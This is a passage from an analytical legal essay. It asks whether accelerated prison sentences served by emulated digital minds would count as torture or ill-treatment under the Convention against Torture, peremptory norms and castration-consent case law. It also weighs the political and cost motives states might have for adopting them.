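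The United States has a narrower definition. Under its *Reservations and Declarations* to the Convention, mental suffering is torture only if someone specifically intended it and it amounts to "prolonged mental harm" from one of a few causes. These are severe physical pain, drugs or "other procedures calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality", and threats of death, such pain or such procedures against the victim or somebody else. The long prison term involves none of these, unless speeding up a mind is itself such a procedure, which is doubtful if the prisoner thinks exactly as before. A prison designed to distort the prisoner's sense of time fits the wording better. Lawyers would also have to argue about whether "prolonged" refers to subjective or outside time, because a mental breakdown that lasted a subjective year would be over in 24 minutes. The Netherlands objected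 that requiring specific intent appeared to narrow the Convention's definition, and declared that the requirement had no effect on American obligations.

### What would the clause exclude?

If the lawful-sanctions clause covers whatever national law allows, it covers all three terms. The monotonous term shows why this reading works badly. If a prison governor chose the grey walls himself, the extra suffering would not come from the sentence, and the clause would not clearly cover it. If parliament wrote the grey walls into the act, the same suffering would be inherent in the sanction, so the state would have more legal protection for cruelty it had made official.

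The results differ if a sanction must also be lawful under international law. The short term breaks no obvious rule. The long term probably violates the Covenant's ban on cruel punishment, because it has no review and no international court has approved a sentence of that length for somebody who would live to finish it. The monotonous term is easier to fault. Under Rule 3 of the Nelson Mandela Rules, prisons must not aggravate the suffering inherent in losing one's liberty, except where discipline or a justified separation requires it. The European Court of Human Rights has a similar test, which it repeated in *Affaire Dvořáček c. République tchèque* (2014), that detention must not cause more distress than is unavoidable when somebody loses their liberty. Deliberate monotony fails that test because the distress it adds is avoidable.

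Under the test that Nigel Rodley proposed as UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, a sanction must be widely accepted as legitimate. He also argued that flogging, which would be unlawful in a police interrogation, doesn't become lawful because a court orders it. This argument is less useful for imprisonment, because it would be unlawful to hold a suspect for ten years to make him confess, yet ten years can be a lawful sentence for robbery. It does count against the monotonous term, because police who used planned monotony to wear a suspect down would be doing more than detaining him, and a court order wouldn't turn that treatment into mere detention.

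| Test | Short term | Long term | Monotonous term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of torture, ignoring the clause as Nowak suggests | Probably not met | Probably met | Met if the monotony causes severe suffering |
| Clause covers whatever national law allows | Excluded from torture | Excluded from torture | Excluded from torture |
| Clause also requires lawfulness under international law | Excluded from torture | Probably not excluded | Not excluded |
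| Clause covers only widely accepted sanctions | Probably excluded | Probably not excluded | Not excluded |
| Article 16 ban on ill-treatment | Probably no breach | Probably a breach | Almost certainly a breach |

The short term is the hardest to condemn. Objecting to its length means objecting to ordinary ten-year sentences too, and anyone who objects to its speed has to identify a harm that the speed causes. The best candidate is that nothing outside can change in time to help the prisoner. Bobby Bostic left a Missouri prison because the state changed its law while he was inside, and no legislature could do that in an afternoon. This is a real disadvantage, but it doesn't look like cruelty, and a prisoner might well accept it to be home within a week.

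### Would passing a law be enough?

A parliament can make the long sentence valid in domestic law, but that would not excuse the state under international law. Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969) bars a state from using its internal law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty". But someone first has to prove that the sentence breaches the Convention against Torture.

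The prisoner might get little benefit from this in domestic courts. The United States declared that Articles 1 to 16 of the Convention are not "self-executing", so an American prisoner can't rely on them in court unless Congress has passed a law implementing them. A judge in such a country could uphold the sentence under domestic law even though the state was breaching the Convention.

### Could the state make an exception for itself?

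A state that foresaw this problem could try a reservation, a statement that it accepts a treaty except for some part or effect of it. States make reservations when they join, so an existing member would have to leave the Convention and rejoin. Article 31 requires a year's notice for leaving, and other governments would presumably understand why the state was doing so.

Governments have tried to make general exceptions for national law, with little lasting success. When Thailand joined the treaty in 2007, it declared that it would interpret "torture" in line with its own penal code. Sweden objected that this left unclear how far Thailand had bound itself, and added that a statement can be a reservation even if it is called a declaration. Thailand has since withdrawn the statement, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Bangladesh declared in 1998 that it would apply the duty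 to compensate torture victims according to its existing laws. France, Finland, Spain and Sweden objected, and Bangladesh withdrew the declaration in February 2026.

An objection doesn't usually keep the other state out of the treaty. When Finland objected to Bangladesh's declaration, it said that the Convention would operate between the two countries without Bangladesh benefiting from its exception. Bangladesh could disagree, and each state could maintain its position unless a court had jurisdiction over the dispute.

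The United States has both made a reservation to Article 16 and objected to another state's. Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden objected in 1996 to the American reservation, which limits Article 16 to treatment the US Constitution already forbids. In 2011 the United States objected to Pakistan's reservations, which also affected Article 16, as incompatible with the purpose of the Convention. A state that wanted to protect the long prison term could copy the American reservation and point out that it has lasted for three decades. That would help only if the state's own constitution allowed the sentence and the sentence did not amount to torture, because the reservation covers only other ill-treatment.

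### Could it stay outside the treaty?

A state that never joins the Convention has no duties under it. India, for example, signed it in 1997 and has not ratified it. But the ban on torture is also a peremptory norm, which is hard for a state to escape, as the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, describes in its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022). These conclusions are not a treaty, but lawyers treat them as a serious statement of the existing rules.

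According to these conclusions, a reservation has no effect on a peremptory norm. A state also can't escape the norm by having objected to it from the beginning, though this sometimes works for ordinary customary law. It can't rely on the usual excuses for breaking international law, such as necessity. If several governments made a treaty that allowed torture as a sentence, the treaty would be void.

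One of the conclusions is that other states must not help to maintain a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, meaning a gross or systematic one. This would matter especially for digital prisons, because a state could run them on rented computers in another country. If the long prison term were torture, a government that knowingly supplied the data centre would also be breaking the law.

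The Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the ban on torture but not the ban on other ill-treatment. The list isn't complete, so the omission doesn't prove that the ban on ill-treatment has a lower status. Still, it gives a state outside the treaties its best argument for a 1,000-year term in a decent prison, which is that the sentence is harsh but not torture. The state would probably still be breaking ordinary customary law, and the Covenant if it had joined it. The argument would be weaker for the monotonous term, because the state built that prison to cause suffering.

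There is good reason to think that "lawful" in the lawful-sanctions clause means more than lawful under a state's own law. The International Law Commission concluded that lawyers should, as far as possible, interpret other rules of international law to fit peremptory norms, and the clause is one of those rules. A government might also argue that the peremptory ban includes the clause, so that its own law decides what the ban covers, but this would let every state rewrite a rule from which no state may depart.

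In practice, a state that wanted these sentences might avoid the bodies that could rule against it. Dominica joined the Convention in 2024 and Saint Lucia in 2026. Both refused to let the Committee against Torture investigate them under its inquiry procedure, and both opted out of the article that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. They are still bound by the ban, but fewer bodies can hold them to it. The Commission's view that any state may act against a breach of a peremptory norm helps a little, provided some state is willing to act.

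A state might instead deny that digital minds are persons, as Idaho did for artificial intelligence in 2022 and Utah did in 2024. It is unclear whether those laws would cover an emulation of a human being. A state that relied on such a law would also have to explain how it had convicted a defendant who was not a person.

### What if the offender agrees?

Many offenders facing ten years in an ordinary prison would probably ask for the shorter term. Courts have considered a similar bargain in cases about castration for sex offenders, which doctors can do surgically or, reversibly, with drugs that lower testosterone.

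In *State v. Brown* (1985), the Supreme Court of South Carolina considered three men who had pleaded guilty to a brutal sexual assault. The trial judge gave each of them the maximum sentence of 30 years, but offered to suspend the rest of it and put them on probation for five years if they agreed to surgical castration. The men wanted the deal, so Roscoe Brown asked the court to order the authorities to carry it out, and the other two tried to drop their appeals. The court refused because it considered castration a form of mutilation, which the state's constitution forbade, and held that a judge can't make an illegal punishment a condition of release. It cited an earlier decision that a judge could not banish a defendant from the state even if he agreed to go.

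All five justices thought the castration condition was void. The two who wrote separately disagreed with the majority only about whether the trial judge needed to resentence the men, although the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported the decision as 3–2.

The court never asked whether the men had chosen freely. On its reasoning, consent can't make a cruel punishment lawful, so an offender could not make the long term lawful by accepting it to avoid execution. The short term isn't clearly cruel, so consent would only have to overcome the objection that the state is interfering with somebody's mind. People do consent to that, for example when they take psychiatric drugs.

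But the consent has to be real. The Marshall Project (2025) quotes a critic of castration laws who says that a choice between castration and ten more years in prison is "not really a choice". It also reports that Michigan's courts found the practice unlawful because it was coercive.

The Czech case shows what such pressure can look like. Karel Dvořáček had a genetic disease that damaged his speech and movement, and doctors linked it to his sexual interest in adolescents. After he committed offences against minors, a court sent him to a psychiatric hospital in November 2007. The day after he arrived, the chief doctor noted that he would probably never leave because he refused both surgical castration and testosterone-lowering drugs. Less than three weeks later, he accepted the drugs. He argued before the European Court of Human Rights that nobody can consent freely when the alternative is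 unlimited confinement. The Czech government replied that the prospect of earlier release doesn't by itself make consent forced, and that he could have chosen psychotherapy, a slower treatment.

The judges found no violation of the ban on ill-treatment. According to Barakatt (2014), in a note for the American Society of International Law, one reason was that they considered the treatment protective and not a "punishment". A state with accelerated sentences could not rely on this reason, since it would be openly punishing people.

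Both sides in the Czech case had a point, and which side's view fits another bargain depends on what the person would be entitled to if they refused. In 2025 the same court ruled that the Czech Republic could not require transgender people to have surgery that would probably sterilise them before it recognised their gender, according to Law and Pluralism's *T.H. v. Czech Republic* (2025). The state owed them that recognition and was withholding it until they had the surgery. An offender who justly faces ten years in prison isn't owed immediate release, so an offer to compress the term looks more like a genuine extra option.

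The state could make acceleration look generous by lengthening the ordinary term, as it could when offering birching in place of prison. In a fair system, judges would therefore have to set the ordinary sentence before knowing whether the offender would ask for acceleration. Ordinary prisons would also have to be decent, since offenders might otherwise accept acceleration just to escape a filthy one.

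The European anti-torture committee, which inspects prisons, has asked for something similar for libido-suppressing drugs. After visiting a Danish prison, it insisted that consent must be "genuinely free and informed" and that prisoners must get written information about side effects. The second requirement would be difficult to meet for the first person to serve an accelerated sentence, because nobody could tell them what the side effects were. Later prisoners could ask people who had already served one.

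Even real consent doesn't settle every legal question. The Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that the legal status of libido-suppressing drugs is unclear even with consent, because the drugs may not benefit the person who takes them. An accelerated sentence is easier to defend on that point, since getting home to one's children years earlier is plainly a benefit. Elischer and Šolc report in *Therapeutic Surgical Castration in the Czech Republic* that the Czech Republic is the last country in the European Union to castrate sex offenders surgically. International bodies have criticised the practice for years, while its defenders call it the last hope for patients whom nothing else has helped.

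### What if most countries adopted it?

Rodley's test has a serious weakness because it treats a sanction as lawful if the international community widely accepts it, so wide adoption could make these long sentences lawful. Suppose that over the next century 150 of the UN's 193 members introduce 1,000-year accelerated sentences for murder. They train judges to impose them, publish statistics on them and stop thinking of them as strange. Under the test's wording, these sentences would start to look lawful, as imprisonment does today.

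Rodley could reply that he never treated acceptance as enough, because he also required imprisonment to meet basic international standards and thought cruel punishments were unlawful by definition. If the long sentence is cruel, it is unlawful however many states adopt it. This is a good reply, but acceptance then matters little, since the argument depends on whether the sentence is cruel. The standards could also change. The UN General Assembly has already rewritten its prison rules once, and 150 states could outvote the rest and rewrite them again.

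A peremptory norm is harder to change. According to the Commission, only a later peremptory norm can modify it, and a very large and representative majority of states would have to accept that no state may depart from the new norm. It's hard to see how a permission to impose 1,000-year sentences could qualify, because a state that never imposed one wouldn't be breaking any rule.

The 150 states wouldn't need to change the norm against torture. They could keep condemning torture while agreeing that the long prison term doesn't qualify. The ban would remain in force but would no longer protect these prisoners. Singapore already takes this approach to caning, which its highest court does not consider severe enough to be torture.

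European case law offers some reassurance. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights wrote that acts it had once called inhuman and degrading might count as torture in future, because human rights required an "increasingly high standard". Evans saw this as a sign that the court was willing to reopen its earlier decisions. On this view, the meaning of torture can grow but should not shrink. But this is one court's policy, and later judges could abandon it.

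For peremptory norms, only acceptance by states counts, and the views of other groups only provide context. If digital minds could not vote, 150 governments could approve a punishment that none of their voters would ever serve. Their approval would be poor evidence that the punishment is humane, because the voters they represent would face no risk from it.

The best way to repair Rodley's test is to treat wide acceptance as evidence that a punishment is legitimate, rather than as what makes it legitimate. Most countries once accepted slavery, and the ban on it is now on the Commission's list of peremptory norms, so even very wide acceptance can be wrong. Acceptance would be fairly good evidence for the short prison term, particularly if it came after years of experience and if former prisoners and other digital minds agreed. It would be much weaker evidence for the long term, because the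 reasons for thinking that term cruel would not have changed.

### Would states want this power?

No survey seems to have asked people whether they would support accelerated sentences. The nearest evidence is a 2019 Gallup poll that asked Americans to choose between two penalties for murder. Life in prison without parole was preferred by 60%, and the death penalty by 36%. This shows that most respondents accept a sentence that lasts until the prisoner dies, but not that they would want one to last 1,000 years, and many of them probably chose it as the milder option.

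Some legislators want harsher penalties than the law allows. Louisiana allowed courts to order chemical castration from 2008, but the state used it only once. Delisha Boyd, a Democratic state legislator, then co-wrote a law that lets judges order surgical castration for people who rape young children. Baptist News Global reported that she wanted "the most severe punishment" for them and that the bill had support from both parties. The single use of chemical castration suggests that politicians may want a severe penalty in the law more than judges want to impose it.

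Saving money could be a stronger motive than anger. The saving that Roache noted for a 1,000-year sentence would also apply to ten-year terms if computing were cheap. At the speed in the imagined act, one computer could run nearly 22,000 years of one person's imprisonment in a calendar year. England and Wales have about 88,000 prisoners, so four such computers could run about as many years of imprisonment each year as the whole prison system does now. This comparison assumes that one computer can run a human mind at that speed, which no existing machine can do, and it leaves out the cost of visits, reviews and doctors.

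Governments already look for ways to keep people out of crowded prisons. Daily Sabah's *UK considers mandatory chemical castration for sex offenders* (2025) reports that an official review forecast a shortage of nearly 9,800 prison places in England and Wales by early 2028. The review's recommendations included wider use of libido-suppressing drugs. A justice minister facing such a shortage might find a short, accelerated sentence very attractive, and would have a reasonable case for it.

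Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible*, a response to Roache's original post, warned that methods created for the worst offenders are "soon enough applied to everyone" who lacks the power or money to avoid them. The post gives no examples, but its claim can be checked against the British drug scheme.

That scheme began in 2022 as a voluntary pilot in south-west England. In May 2025 the justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that it would expand to 20 prisons and said she was considering making it compulsory, as Jamaica Gleaner's *UK to roll out chemical castration for sex offenders* (2025) reported. The review had recommended a voluntary scheme and stressed "valid, informed consent", according to a BMJ blog. Mahmood's successor, David Lammy, planned to offer the drugs to about 6,400 offenders and also considered compulsion, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government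 to expand chemical castration trial for sex offenders*. But ACSOL's *Thousands of sex offenders in England and Wales could get chemical castration* reports that ministers in Andy Burnham's government were reconsidering compulsion while expanding the voluntary scheme.

The offer spread quickly, and the idea of making the drugs compulsory followed within three years, though the government had not adopted it. This partly supports the warning. The drugs have so far been limited to sex offenders, and Louisiana's chemical castration law hardly spread, whereas Singapore has extended caning to scammers.

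Accelerated sentences could spread more easily than any of these. A state that wants to cane or castrate more people needs willing staff, and some British experts have said they would refuse to take part in a compulsory drug scheme. Once the simulated prison existed, a parliament could turn the short term into the long one by adding two zeros to the number in the act, without needing new cells or guards. The prisoner would still be released before the end of the month.
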